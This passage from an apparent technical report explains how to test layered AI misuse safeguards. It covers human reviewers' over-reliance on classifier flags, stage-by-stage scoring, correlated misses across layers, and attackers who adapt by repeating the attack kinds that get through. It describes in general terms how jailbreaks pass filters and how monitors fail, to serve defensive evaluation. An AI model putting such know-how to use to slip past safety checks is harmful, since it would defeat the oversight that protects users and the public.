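| Missing a threat because nothing flagged it | Reviewers close unflagged threats quickly and open little of the conversation | Reviewers who can't see flags catch more of the same threats |
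| Accepting a wrong flag | Reviewers ban harmless users for the category named in the flag, and many win their appeals | Reviewers who can't see flags clear more of the same users |
| Dismissing a right flag | Reviewers close flagged threats within seconds | Reviewers dismiss fewer of the same flags when a larger share of all flags is right |

Paying attention to flags can be reasonable. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million conversations a month, the classifier caught 90 of 100 real threats, so an unflagged conversation had about a one in 10 million chance of being a threat. It makes sense for a reviewer to only glance at it, at least until attackers learn what the classifier doesn't flag. Reliance becomes a problem when reviewers miss threats they would have recognized without the software.

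Reviewers at an AI company mostly see flagged conversations, but some unflagged threats can reach them through user reports or random samples of traffic. A flagged conversation can also contain a threat that the flag doesn't point to.

### Airport screeners who dismiss right alarms

Some airports use software that draws a red frame around possible explosives in X-ray images. The screener then decides whether to send the bag for a further search. David Huegli and two colleagues tested 122 airport screeners on a simulator with three versions of this software. He describes the results in *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening.

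| Simulated software | Explosives it flags | Harmless bags it flags | Share of alarms that are right | Share of alarms the screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High hit rate | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Testers have to count responses to right and wrong alarms separately, because the overall response rate can't distinguish excellent judgement from random choice. The screeners acted on about 30% of alarms, roughly the share that were right. They could have done so by acting on every right alarm and no wrong ones, or by picking 30% of the alarms at random.

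These screeners were somewhere in between. They acted on right alarms more often than on wrong ones, but with the 86% software they still dismissed about half of the right alarms on bare explosives, which are harder to recognize than complete bombs. Searching after every alarm would have caught more of these explosives.

Besides a control group, testers need to compare reviewers' results with the number of threats they would catch if they acted on every flag. The two more accurate versions helped screeners a lot with bare explosives, so a comparison with unaided screeners alone would have looked good even though screeners were ignoring many correct alarms.

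The screeners' scepticism also helped them clear most of the false alarms from the 86% software, so they stopped about as few harmless bags as they did with the other two versions.

The problem may be worse at real checkpoints. The figures in the table imply that about 9% of the simulated bags contained explosives. According to CASRA, the rate at checkpoints is 1% to 2%, even counting fictional images and covert tests. At that rate, only 4% to 8% of the 86% software's alarms would be correct. If screeners' willingness to act on alarms fell along with that share, they would dismiss even more of the correct ones, though this experiment can't show how far it would fall.

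CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every alarmed bag for a further search if fewer than half of the alarms are right. This seems feasible at an airport when the software flags about 5% of bags. The advice doesn't carry over well to an AI company, where the reviewer's check is the further search. If reviewers acted on every flag in the earlier example, they would punish about 100,000 harmless users a month to catch 90 dangerous ones. The company could instead require a more careful look before anyone closes a flag in the most serious categories.

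An alarm can also distract a screener from a different threat in the same bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, randomly assigned 112 professional screeners to three versions of explosives detection software with the same hit rate. In one version, false alarms appeared only on harmless bags. In the second, they appeared on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and in the third, on both kinds of bag. The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when alarms pointed to the wrong part of the bag. There was no such clear pattern for guns, which are easier to see.

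The screeners recognized most of the wrong alarms, so they weren't following the software blindly. Perhaps they checked the frame, decided it contained no explosive and felt finished with the bag. A misuse reviewer could do the same when the classifier highlights a harmless chemistry question and misses a threat against a named person 40 messages later. The review log would show a wrong flag and a correct dismissal. To detect this failure, testers need to record both where the threat is and what the flag points to.

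### Luggage searches by people with an imperfect aid

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images, half of which contained one. The novices uncovered each image bit by bit with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of the image each novice searched. For half of the images, a green or red signal indicated whether there was a threat. The signal was right 85% of the time.

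The novices were right 88.3% of the time on their own and 86.3% of the time with the signal. The reported averages imply that they found about 90% of the threats either way, but raised false alarms on about 13% of harmless images without the signal and 17% with it. The small drop in accuracy therefore came mostly from accepting wrong flags.

With the signal, the novices also searched less of the harmless images before deciding. This could make them miss threats that the signal had missed, but the experiment can hardly show whether it did, because each person saw only two such threats. A test at an AI company will also have too few of these cases if the classifier rarely misses the threats that testers send, so testers need to deliberately add threats that it doesn't flag.

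Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found in two earlier experiments that a person and an aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also reports that people often get less out of an aid than is statistically possible. A company therefore can't assume that pairing a reviewer with a classifier will give it the full benefit of both, even if one of them is good on its own.

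### Cancers that the software missed

Mammography offers better evidence on unflagged threats because researchers can find out which women had cancer. *The message matters* describes an over-reliance effect found in several studies. Readers miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly, but they miss more of the cancers it fails to mark than they would without the software.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms along with the CAD software's marks. Thirty sets contained cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software had marked the right place in only ten. The readers called back 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with about 80% in ordinary practice.

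This result alone could not show whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see. So the researchers gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the software, and they called back 68%. Hard cases therefore explain roughly 12 points of the drop from 80%, which leaves 16 for the software or for differences between the two groups. The gap was largest for cancers with no marks at all:

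| What the software did with the cancer | Called back by readers with the software | Called back by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it, so the gap remained.

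Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first results. The readers with software also did nine points worse on cancers it had marked correctly, where it should have helped. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it may mean this group was more reluctant to call women back in general. If so, the effect of missing marks was closer to 16 points than 25.

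The readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it caught a larger share of the cancers. Of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share this time as before. Reviewers may therefore not notice when a classifier gets worse, for example after an update.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool had missed, the median hit rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For healthy women the tool had wrongly flagged, readers were right more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%).

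Both changes would follow if readers became more reluctant to call women back in the second round. Every reader did the unaided round first, so practice or a change of habits could have contributed. But the 32-point drop is large, and there was also a drop in 2004.

Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the tool had missed. They fixated 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These differences look too small to explain the whole drop, so some readers probably saw the cancer and decided it was harmless. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when the software's mark was wrong. If misuse reviewers do the same, measuring their reading time won't reveal all of their over-reliance.

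Readers may also follow a wrong suggestion over their own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

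Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time. The figures somewhat exaggerate the harm, because nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, and correct ones presumably raised the 80% figure. Also, a rating in the wrong category isn't always a missed cancer.

### Why AI helped in the Swedish trial

The best evidence in favour of automated aids comes from a randomized trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the healthy women. The trial took place in ordinary screening, with roughly seven or eight cancers per 1,000 women, so the benefit isn't an artefact of a test set with unusually many cancers.

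ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses in the trial, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI also decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, so the trial tested the whole screening process, not just the effect of the AI's marks on readers.

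The Swedish result is compatible with the laboratory ones. Readers can miss more of the cancers that AI doesn't mark and still find more overall, if the AI marks enough of the others. The software in the 2004 study missed 20 of 30 cancers and the tool in the 2026 reader study missed 14 of 40, both by design, because the researchers wanted to see what happens when software fails.

The radiologists' society RSNA (2025) reported on an eye-tracking study in which AI improved mammogram readers' accuracy and drew their attention to suspicious areas. The readers also spent less time on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. That shift in attention helps when the AI is right, but it is harmful when the cancer is somewhere else.

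A misuse filter differs from cancer screening in ways that make the Swedish benefit harder to count on. Tumours don't change their appearance to avoid the software, so the share it marks this year is a good guide to next year's share. Screening programmes also know roughly how common cancer is, and they learn about most of their misses because most women with a missed cancer eventually receive a diagnosis. The researchers used two years of such diagnoses to calculate the hit rates. An AI company rarely gets such feedback, so it can't calculate a hit rate from real traffic and has to add its own test threats.

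### Whether more flags can make oversight worse

A company that worries about misses may be tempted to flag more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that this can backfire because reviewers get tired. His evidence is a computer model, not a study of people. In the model, software scores 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take and sends the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action after n reviews is

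max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

C is the number of reviews the simulated reviewer can do before tiring. With a C of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, starts to miss some after 25 reviews, and catches only one in five after 65. If the software sends every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. Under the best policy, the software sends 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones get through. With a C of 50, 39% of the dangerous actions get through if the software sends everything, and 22% get through under the best policy, which sends 72% of the actions.

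Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption about fatigue. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas real reviewers take breaks and a company can hire more of them. The model is a good reason to measure fatigue, but it doesn't justify adopting 64% as a target.

A company can use ordinary test items to measure how reviewers' hit rate changes with workload. Testers can spread flagged threats randomly over a shift, record how many flags each reviewer has already handled, and plot the hit rate against that number. To separate fatigue from distrust, they can give some reviewers longer queues with the usual share of correct flags, and others queues of the usual length with a smaller share of correct flags. Fatigue should lower the hit rate in the longer queues, and distrust should lower it in the queues with more false flags.

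Experiments give mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports the effect in its title, but Rieger and colleagues found no sign that time pressure made their novices depend more on the automated signal. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases experts abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

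The pathology experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor way to find over-reliance.

### How to run the test

The test needs four kinds of conversation: flagged threats, unflagged threats, flagged harmless conversations and unflagged harmless ones. Experts should agree on which are threats before any reviewer sees them, and rate how hard each one is to recognize. In the 2004 mammography study, six experienced readers estimated how many colleagues would call back each woman with cancer, and their estimates correlated strongly with the actual numbers (0.84).

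Threats that a classifier misses are often harder for people to catch too. The unaided readers in 2004 found 90% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly but only 46% of those with no marks. So if reviewers catch more flagged threats than unflagged ones, that doesn't prove they rely too heavily on flags. The cleanest test is to randomly assign reviewers to see the same test conversation with or without a flag. Any difference larger than chance must then come from the flag. Testers should do this only with test conversations and never hide or invent a flag on a real user's account.

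Invented flags have to be plausible, because an obviously wrong one, such as a terrorism flag on a cake recipe, would reveal the test to reviewers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that changed 30% of an AI's ratings by just one category without telling the six radiologists.

A control group should review the same queue with all flags, scores and highlights hidden. If the queue normally contains only flagged conversations, reviewers will know each one was flagged even with the label hidden, so testers can mix in a random sample of unflagged traffic for both groups. The control group may miss real threats, so another reviewer with the normal display should recheck its decisions on real users.

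Random assignment matters because the groups in 2004 may have differed from the start. If there are too few reviewers for two groups, each reviewer can work both with and without flags, on different conversations. Half should start with flags and half without, so that practice doesn't favour one condition.

The share of flags that are correct should stay close to what reviewers see at work, because the airport screeners' willingness to act closely followed that share. A separate session in which half of the flags are correct would probably make reviewers look more trusting than they are. Adding test threats slowly to the ordinary queue avoids this problem but takes months. A faster test can compare the two groups fairly if both see the same number of threats, although reliance may change when threats are common.

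With 80% power, detecting a difference between hit rates of 70% and 40% takes about 42 unflagged threats per group, and detecting a difference between 70% and 90% takes about 62 flagged threats per group. These numbers assume independent decisions, so showing the same ten threats to many reviewers does not replace using a varied set.

Another option is to have reviewers decide first, then show them the flag and let them change their answer. The log then shows directly which decisions the flag improved and which it made worse. But this changes the task being tested. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched first and then saw the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, with no more false alarms. However, they missed more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% compared with 6%. Rieger and Manzey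 found that an aid protected people against time pressure only if the advice came after their own look. Deciding first is therefore worth testing as a possible fix, alongside the normal display and the control group.

### When an aid helps overall

In a hypothetical test, reviewers without flags catch 70% of threats. Reviewers with flags catch 90% of the flagged threats but only 40% of the unflagged ones. Whether the flags help overall depends on what share of threats the classifier flags.

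If it flags 80 of 100 threats, reviewers catch 72 of those and eight of the other 20, for a total of 80. That is ten more than without flags. If it flags only 50, they catch 45 and 20, a total of 65, and the company would catch more threats by hiding the flags. The two ways of working are equal when the classifier flags 60 threats, because reviewers then catch 54 and 16. In general, the break-even share is

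(unaided rate − rate on unflagged threats) / (rate on flagged threats − rate on unflagged threats),

which here is (70 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 60%.

This calculation applies when reviewers see unflagged items as well as flagged ones, as they do with carry-on bags. It also assumes that unaided reviewers would find the threats the classifier flags as easy to catch as those it misses. Suppose instead that they would catch 80% of the threats it flags and 50% of those it misses. The flags then raise detection by ten points for the first group and lower it by ten for the second, so the break-even share falls to 50%.

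The estimate is also quite uncertain in a small test. If reviewers catch 40% of 42 unflagged threats, their true hit rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 55%. Even if the other two rates were exact, the break-even share could be anywhere from 43% to 69%. Testing four times as many unflagged threats would narrow that range to between 53% and 65%. A company whose classifier flags 60% of threats needs that precision, but it is unnecessary if the classifier flags 90%, which is well above both ranges.

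A company near the break-even share might still keep the flags if they save time or reduce false alarms. It should recheck the share after every classifier update, because reviewers may go on trusting the flags as much as before.

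## How to score each layer and estimate what gets past all of them

Testers should follow every attempt through the filter and record where it stopped. If they record only whether it succeeded, the company learns that some attempts get through but not which layers failed to stop them. The table shows 100 invented attempts on an AI service that relies on human reviewers to ban dangerous users.

| Stage | What the tester records | Attempts that pass | Share of those that reached the stage |
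|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | Did the classifier score the threat above its threshold? | 90 | 90% |
| Flagged | Did the system create a flag? | 88 | 98% |
| Passed to a person | Did a reviewer open it? | 80 | 91% |
| Judged correctly | Did the reviewer call it a threat? | 56 | 70% |
| Acted on | Did a ban follow within the agreed time? | 50 | 89% |

When the classifier misses a threat, the tester should leave the reviewer's entry blank, because the threat never reached the reviewer. Counting these threats as reviewer misses would lower the reviewers' hit rate from 70% to 56%.

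Reviewers account for 24 of the 50 failures and the classifier for 10. Fixing a stage adds fewer bans than the number of failures it caused, because later stages can still miss the attempts it now catches. A perfect classifier would raise the number of bans from 50 to about 56, and perfect reviewers to about 71. Getting the eight unopened flags reviewed would take more staff or a better queue, and retraining wouldn't help.

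### Recording what happened before asking why

TSA has had a similar tool since April 2016. Its testers record which task an officer failed, such as interpreting the X-ray image, and which step of that task went wrong. They are also asked whether the root cause was that the officer didn't know the procedure, carried it out badly or didn't consider it important enough.

In 2019 GAO found that testers chose one of these three causes (which one is secret) more often than the other two. The headquarters testers GAO watched said they chose it by default after ruling out the others. A 2017 Department of Homeland Security evaluation had already found that testers weren't sure what the three causes meant.

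This is hardly the testers' fault, since they can't see what an officer knows or considers important. But a default answer can do more harm than a blank, because it may send hundreds of officers to the wrong training. Testers should mainly record what they can observe or find in the logs. The TSA Inspection office's forms include the time the tester entered the checkpoint, whether the officer stopped the belt to look at the bag, and the brand of X-ray machine. For an AI service, the equivalents are the classifier's score, the product version, how long the reviewer had the conversation open, and the reviewer's decision.

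The form should allow "cause unknown". If two people assign causes separately and often disagree, the company shouldn't base its training on them.

### How much a small count can show

Dividing a test into stages leaves fewer attempts for each stage. In the invented example, the reviewers judged 80 threats and caught 70% of them, but their true hit rate could plausibly be between 59% and 80%.

That range is a 95% exact interval. It excludes rates so low that a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that a count as low or lower would occur less than 2.5% of the time. For example, if a filter fails 40% of the time, four independent attempts will all succeed about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴), so four successes in four attempts are barely compatible with a filter that stops 60% of attempts.

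| Test | Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airports, 2015 | 67 of 70 | 96% | 88% to 99% |
| US federal buildings, 2024 | 13 of 27 | 48% | 29% to 68% |
| Cologne-Bonn airport, 2016 (covert attempts) | 6 of 12 | 50% | 21% to 79% |
| AI chatbots, 2026 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |

A test in which nobody gets through doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the upper limit for n trials without an event as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. For more than about 30 trials this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty attempts without a failure leave room for a failure rate of up to about 10%, and a company that wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300. (The rule is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided interval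 like those in the table would be about 3.7/n.)

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against concluding that a treatment is safe because no harms were recorded, and advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same advice applies to chatbot tests, because experts who don't recognize dangerous answers will report zero failures even when the chatbot gave some.

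### What the interval leaves out

All of these intervals treat the attempts as independent random draws from the attacks that matter. Even when TSA picks airports at random, testers choose the items and hiding places. The interval of 88% to 99% is a reasonable guide to the failure rate if similar auditors took similar objects to similar checkpoints. With objects much easier to find, the failure rate could fall far below 88%.

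For an AI service, Clymer and colleagues want experts to build a representative set of harmful requests before red teaming starts. If testers draw at random from this set, the interval will hold for the set. Whether it also holds for real attacks depends on how well the experts have guessed what attackers will ask.

Repeating the same requests also gives less information than making the same number of attempts with different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran an automated attack three times on an unprotected language model, using the same 100 harmful requests each time. Success on a given request had an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. The 300 attempts therefore estimate the success rate on harmful requests in general only about as precisely as 134 attempts that each use a different request.

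Airport tests have the same problem when the same officers screen several attempts. TSA ran 280 tests of one scenario. If results within groups of ten had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would grow from about six percentage points to eight.

The interval also excludes scoring errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a person label 618 of the models' responses, most of them hard to judge. The person labeled 494 as harmful, while the automated grader labeled only 402 as harmful. A larger test graded the same way would narrow the interval without correcting these errors.

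### When either layer can stop an attempt and when both must agree

Suppose a machine catches 90% of threats, a person catches 70%, and their misses are independent. If either can stop a threat alone, one gets through only when both miss it, which happens 3% of the time (10% × 30%), so the filter catches 97%. If both must flag a threat to stop it, the filter catches only 63% (90% × 70%). *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls these the OR rule and the AND rule.

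The false alarms move the other way. If the machine wrongly flags 5% of harmless items and the person 2%, again independently, the results are:

| Arrangement | Threats stopped | Harmless items stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90% | 5% |
| Either can stop the attempt | 97% | 6.9% |
| Both must agree | 63% | 0.1% |

When reviewers see only the items a filter flags, and nothing happens until they decide, the filter and the reviewer must both agree before any action is taken. Adding a reviewer to such a filter lowers its hit rate from 90% to 63%. The reviewer may still be worth adding, because this spares nearly all harmless users, but it would be misleading to call the reviewer an additional line of defence.

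When a filter flags a request, many AI services automatically block the answer and also send the flag to a reviewer. Then 90% of harmful requests fail whatever the reviewer decides, and 63% of attackers lose their accounts. The bans don't stop any first requests, but they may prevent later ones. For 97% of harmful requests to fail, a person would have to review every request, flagged or not, in time to stop the attempt.

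Two classifiers in sequence can also work under the both-must-agree rule. In the version of Anthropic's filter that *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested on live traffic, a probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges. The second classifier can't catch an attack that the first stage doesn't escalate, so in an earlier two-stage version, Anthropic's researchers set the first threshold loosely enough to flag the vast majority of their red team's attacks. A company that has people review what a classifier flags should probably do the same, as far as its reviewers can handle the extra flags.

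Test results can also depend on how the scorer treats a request for human review. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of fixed rules and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take with its tools. The safeguards should have blocked 560 of these. A judge could allow an action, warn about it, block it or ask for human review, and one judge asked for review on 47 of the 560. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every review counted as a catch and 9.8% if every review counted as a miss. Yang scored everything both ways, and the choice of method reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that asked for review most often.

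A company that has measured how often its reviewers catch dangerous actions can calculate the miss rate of judge and reviewers together. If the reviewers catch 70% of the dangerous actions that this judge sends them, the combined miss rate is about 4%.

### Why the same attacks get past several layers

Both the 97% and the 63% depend on independence. For two layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of threats that both miss is

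m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.3, the either-stops filter catches 93% instead of 97%, and the both-must-agree filter catches 67% instead of 63%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains the pattern: when two tests tend to agree, the second has a higher hit rate on cases the first has caught and a lower one on cases it has missed.

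The stage-by-stage table avoids this problem because the reviewers' 70% comes from threats that the classifier had already passed to them. Multiplying the shares therefore gives the right total whether or not the misses are independent. The total can be wrong when the rates come from separate tests and the misses aren't independent. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical researchers commonly assume independence, partly because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests' results depend on each other.

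A hypothetical three-layer filter shows how large the error can be. Any one layer can stop an attack. Most attacks are fairly easy to catch, but a few are hard for every layer.

| | Ordinary attacks | Hard attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Each layer misses | 20% | 90% | 23.5% |
| All three layers miss | 0.8% | 72.9% | 4.4% |

Of all attacks, 4.4% get past all three layers, and 83% of those are hard attacks. Someone who tested each layer separately would find a miss rate of 23.5% each time and predict that 1.3% get through (0.235³), less than a third of the true rate. The estimate is this far off even though the misses of any two layers have a correlation of only about 0.13, which a small test could easily fail to detect.

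A fourth layer of the same kind would also reduce the leak by a smaller proportion than multiplication predicts. Multiplication predicts a drop from 1.3% to 0.3%, but the leak would really fall from 4.4% to 3.4%. Halving one existing layer's miss rate on the hard attacks, from 90% to 45%, would cut the leak to 2.6% without adding a fourth.

One reason layers can share hard cases is common training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. It also describes a test of 12 AI models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote of five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors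 had been independent.

Another reason is that one layer changes the information the next one receives. The mammography experiments suggest that a missing flag can make a reviewer less careful. Both layers can then miss the same threat, even if the reviewer would have recognized it when working alone.

A gap in the company's policy can let harmful requests past every layer. If the policy doesn't cover a kind of harmful request, engineers won't train the classifier to catch it, and reviewers who follow the policy will let it through. In GAO's test, if the ChatGPT responses that complied with OpenAI's policy were enough to plan an attack, even a reviewer who applied that policy perfectly would have approved them.

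Testers will miss such a gap if they use the same policy to write their threats or score the answers. Some threats should therefore come from outside experts who haven't read the policy.

### How much the misses of AI safeguards overlap

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Until recently there were few measurements of how often they do in AI safeguards. Yang's are the most useful for someone choosing a new layer:

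| Pair of safeguards | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge halved the miss rate, but multiplying the two judges' separate miss rates predicts a much larger drop. Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. Two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules with one judge to about 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered.

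A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added. Depending on the combination, three judges together missed 19 to 32 dangerous actions, counting requests for review as misses. The rules caught 17 to 28 of these, and a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the layer caught no more of the actions that the judges had missed. A company comparing two layers should therefore test both on the threats that get past its present filter.

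The evidence for simple rules has limits. They missed 53% of a separate set of actions, mostly from areas the rules weren't written for, and nobody in the study adapted attacks to evade them. Yang also doesn't claim to have proved that the rules and the judges fail independently, because the sample was too small.

Layers that share training data don't always miss the same cases. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* was trained on the same kind of data as the text classifiers but still complemented them well. How much two layers' misses overlap may depend more on what each layer examines than on who built it.

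Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an assembled filter, with seven safeguards around a small open model from 2023. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, did nearly all the work. With it, about 2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3% when it worked alone. The other six are more informative about layering:

| Estimate for the six weaker safeguards | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
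| Multiplying their separate rates | 14% |
| Counting requests on which all six failed in separate tests | 47% |
| Attacking the six together | 57% |

The 14% estimate is so far off mainly because five of the six safeguards stopped almost nothing. 26% of the attacks failed even without safeguards, and multiplying the six rates counts those failures six times. Testers should always run the same attacks on the unprotected model, so that they don't credit a layer with failures it didn't cause.

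The gap between 47% and 57% is harder to explain. The layers may interfere with each other. But a request also counts toward the lower figure only if six separate attacks on it all succeed, and some will fail by chance. Either way, testing the layers separately made the filter look better than it was.

Testing the safeguards separately also made the system look more convenient for harmless users than it was. The separate tests suggested the seven safeguards would refuse 60 of 100 harmless requests, but together they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. These percentages are weak evidence about today's commercial services, whose models and safeguards are different, but the test is worth repeating on them.

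Differences in the difficulty of the requests explained about 71% of the overlap between the six weaker safeguards, by one measure. On a model that refused more readily, the figure was 34%. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty. So part of the overlap seems to work as in the three-layer example, but nobody has established how much.

### Whether people and machines miss different threats

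People and software look at things differently, so their misses may rarely coincide. Two mammography studies offer some support for this. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the cancers AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, while those radiologists missed had a median of 21 mm. But the researchers picked these 26 cases because the AI and the radiologists had disagreed, so the study can't show how often both miss the same cancer.

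*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* covered 95 cancers. At least one human first reader missed each of 15, and AI missed eight. Seven of the AI's eight misses were masses, compared with seven of the readers' 15. The mix of cancers missed again differed, but the published breakdown doesn't give the number that both missed.

The 2004 mammography experiment points the other way. Readers without software found 90% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, but only about 57% of the others. If software with the same pattern caught 80% of cancers, about 8.6% would get past both it and an unaided reader. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 3.3%. This is a rough calculation from 30 cases chosen to include many software failures, but it is a good reason not to assume that a human reviewer's misses are independent of a classifier's.

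### Estimating the total

The most direct estimate comes from sending the same threats through the whole filter and counting how many get past every layer. Each automated layer should also log its verdict on every test threat, including those an earlier layer stopped, to help show why some get through. Reviewers should also get some of the threats the classifier missed, as in the test for over-reliance.

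If a company knows only each layer's separate miss rate, it should give a range for the joint miss rate. When any layer can stop an attempt, the joint rate can't exceed the lowest single miss rate. For the three-layer filter, the range runs from 1.3% if the layers miss attacks independently to 23.5% if they all miss the same attacks. The joint rate could be lower than 1.3% only if the layers tended to miss different attacks, which a company shouldn't assume without evidence.

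Sorting the test threats by difficulty narrows this range. The layers' misses are more likely to be independent within a group of similar threats, so testers can multiply the layers' miss rates within each group and then average the results, weighting each group by its share of attacks. In the three-layer example this gives the correct 4.4%. Experts should sort the threats before the test, because groups based on which threats got through would depend on the result being estimated.

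A random sample of 100 attacks would contain only about five hard ones, so testers should include more of them and correct for the oversampling afterwards. With 60 hard attacks, they could estimate the 73% rate for hard attacks to within about 11 percentage points, and the total would be between roughly 3.8% and 5.0%.

That range is still based on the assumption that hard attacks make up 5% of the total. If the true share is 10%, about 8% of attacks get through, and the testers can't discover the mistake by running more trials, because they chose the mix themselves. An attacker who can tell which attacks are hard will use only those, and about 73% of them will succeed.

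## How to test against attackers who adapt

In the three-layer example, the 4.4% failure rate applies to a crowd who know nothing about the filter, and the 73% rate applies to one person who has found its weak spot.

An attacker can get from one to the other without inside knowledge. Suppose he tries attacks at random until one works, which takes about 23 tries on average, and then repeats the same kind. Most attacks that get through are hard ones, so his next attempt has about a 60% chance of getting through. Testers who start afresh after every success won't observe this increase.

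The choice of repair also depends on which attacker the company has in mind:

| Change to the filter | Random attacks that get through | Hard attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 73% |
| Catch every ordinary attack | 3.6% | 73% |
| Add a fourth layer of the same kind | 3.4% | 66% |
| Halve one layer's miss rate on hard attacks | 2.6% | 36% |

Catching every ordinary attack improves the average failure rate but doesn't help against an attacker who chooses the kind of attack that filters miss most often. Testers should therefore report the failure rate for the worst group of attacks alongside the average.

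In a small test, though, the worst group's failure rate is partly due to chance. If testers make ten attempts in each of ten groups and the true failure rate is 20% everywhere, at least one group will show a rate of 40% or more in about 72% of such tests. Testers should test the worst group again with new attempts and report the second result.

### Retries and the price of a failed attempt

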